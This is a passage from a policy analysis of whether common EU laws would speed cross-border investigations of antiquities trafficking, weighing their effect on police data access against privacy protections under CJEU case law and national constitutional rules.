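The common offence would help most once police knew whom they were investigating. Country D could no longer refuse to answer on the grounds that the sale was not a crime there, and a judge in country A could order access to the seller's messages. The common offence would help less while the unit was still trying to find the network, because the unit would still need permission to scrape listings and a good reason to connect the records.

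Common data-protection rules would make the least difference to the speed of the investigation. They would mainly benefit people whom the tool linked by mistake. If the director turned out to be a namesake, he or she could make the same kind of request in each country, with the same deadline and the same right to a check by the supervisory authority. Police would also know which roles and restrictions to attach to the director's record before sending it. But these benefits would depend on enforcement, and a new regulation would not provide technical staff to an authority that has too few.

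Common powers could produce the quickest lead, because a joint search might find the chain at once instead of after 21 days of successive requests. But an EIO for the warehouse search can take another 120 days, so even an instant joint search would cut the maximum normal wait only from 141 days to 120, or by about 15%. Those three weeks might still matter more than their share of the total wait, because the seller's listing could disappear in that time.

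None of the three laws would raise the chain's chance of being right above the 51% estimated earlier. A common powers law could make an error more harmful, because police in four countries might see a false chain before anyone checked it. The unit would still need to compare the figurines with photographs and find out who ran the seller's account.

A common law also would not make the four countries' rules identical. Brodie and colleagues' interviewees said that countries had implemented EU laws and international conventions on cultural goods so differently that there was little uniformity. For the invented offence, country A could set a maximum sentence of three years and country D ten years. Country D might then permit a telephone tap that country A reserves for more serious crimes. Its courts might also admit evidence that country A's courts would exclude.

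### Would common rules spread intrusive powers?

Campaigners fear that more uniform law would mainly give police more data. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) warns that the June proposal would give Europol unprecedented access to data on current and potential cross-border investigations. Computer Weekly's *EU proposes tech-backed expansion of Europol policing agency* (2026) reports that the plans have put the EU at odds with human-rights groups. This concern is well founded for police powers shared across countries, but shared definitions of offences can also give police more data, in a way that is easier to miss.

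Under the present rules, raising an offence's maximum sentence from two years to three would also let a judge order the disclosure of a seller's private messages. The same threshold would apply to a collector with one undocumented coin and a gang that had emptied a burial site. Lawmakers who want a common offence for cultural goods could limit this effect by reserving the three-year maximum for organised, repeated or high-value trafficking.

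Judges can also limit access to data. In case C-178/22, which concerned stolen mobile phones in Italy, the CJEU ruled in 2024 that a national law could allow access to telephone records that reveal a great deal about someone's private life if the offence has a maximum sentence of at least three years. But the court deciding on access must be able to refuse if the offence is clearly not serious given conditions in that country. A judge could apply similar reasoning to the collector's coin, since an e-Evidence order must also be proportionate.

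Common police powers could be broader or narrower than national ones, depending on how strict the common rules are and what each country already allows. An EU law with narrow purposes and deletion deadlines would improve data protection in a country whose police law barely limits scraping. France allows scraping only for selected customs and tax offences, so the same law could give police there a new power.

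The Charter applies to EU laws and to national laws that implement them. Any limit on privacy or data protection must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. The CJEU enforces these requirements against EU lawmakers too, and in 2014 it struck down a directive that required telephone and internet companies to keep data about practically everyone's communications. A law that put every antiquities seller into a permanent police graph would face a serious challenge on the same grounds, even if all 27 governments supported it.

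However, a fully uniform law could weaken protections that go beyond the Charter. In *Melloni* (C-399/11, 2013), Spain's Constitutional Court had to decide whether to surrender a man whom Italy had convicted in his absence. Spanish constitutional law allowed surrender only if he could challenge the conviction in Italy. The CJEU held that Spain could not add this condition, because EU law had already settled when countries must surrender people convicted in their absence.

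A similar conflict could arise over police analysis. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court requires an identifiable danger before police use the most powerful preventive analysis tools. If an EU law fully settled when police may use such tools, German courts would mainly have to test that law against the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the German requirement might no longer apply. If the EU law set only minimum protections, Germany could keep its stricter rule, but its police might be unable to join some analyses that other countries allowed.

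Lawmakers could accept that difference and still remove some of the obstacles in the figurine case. For example, they could require every country to answer requests about looted antiquities, and set EU-wide limits on the data police may add to a joint graph. Each country could still exclude more data, such as witness statements.
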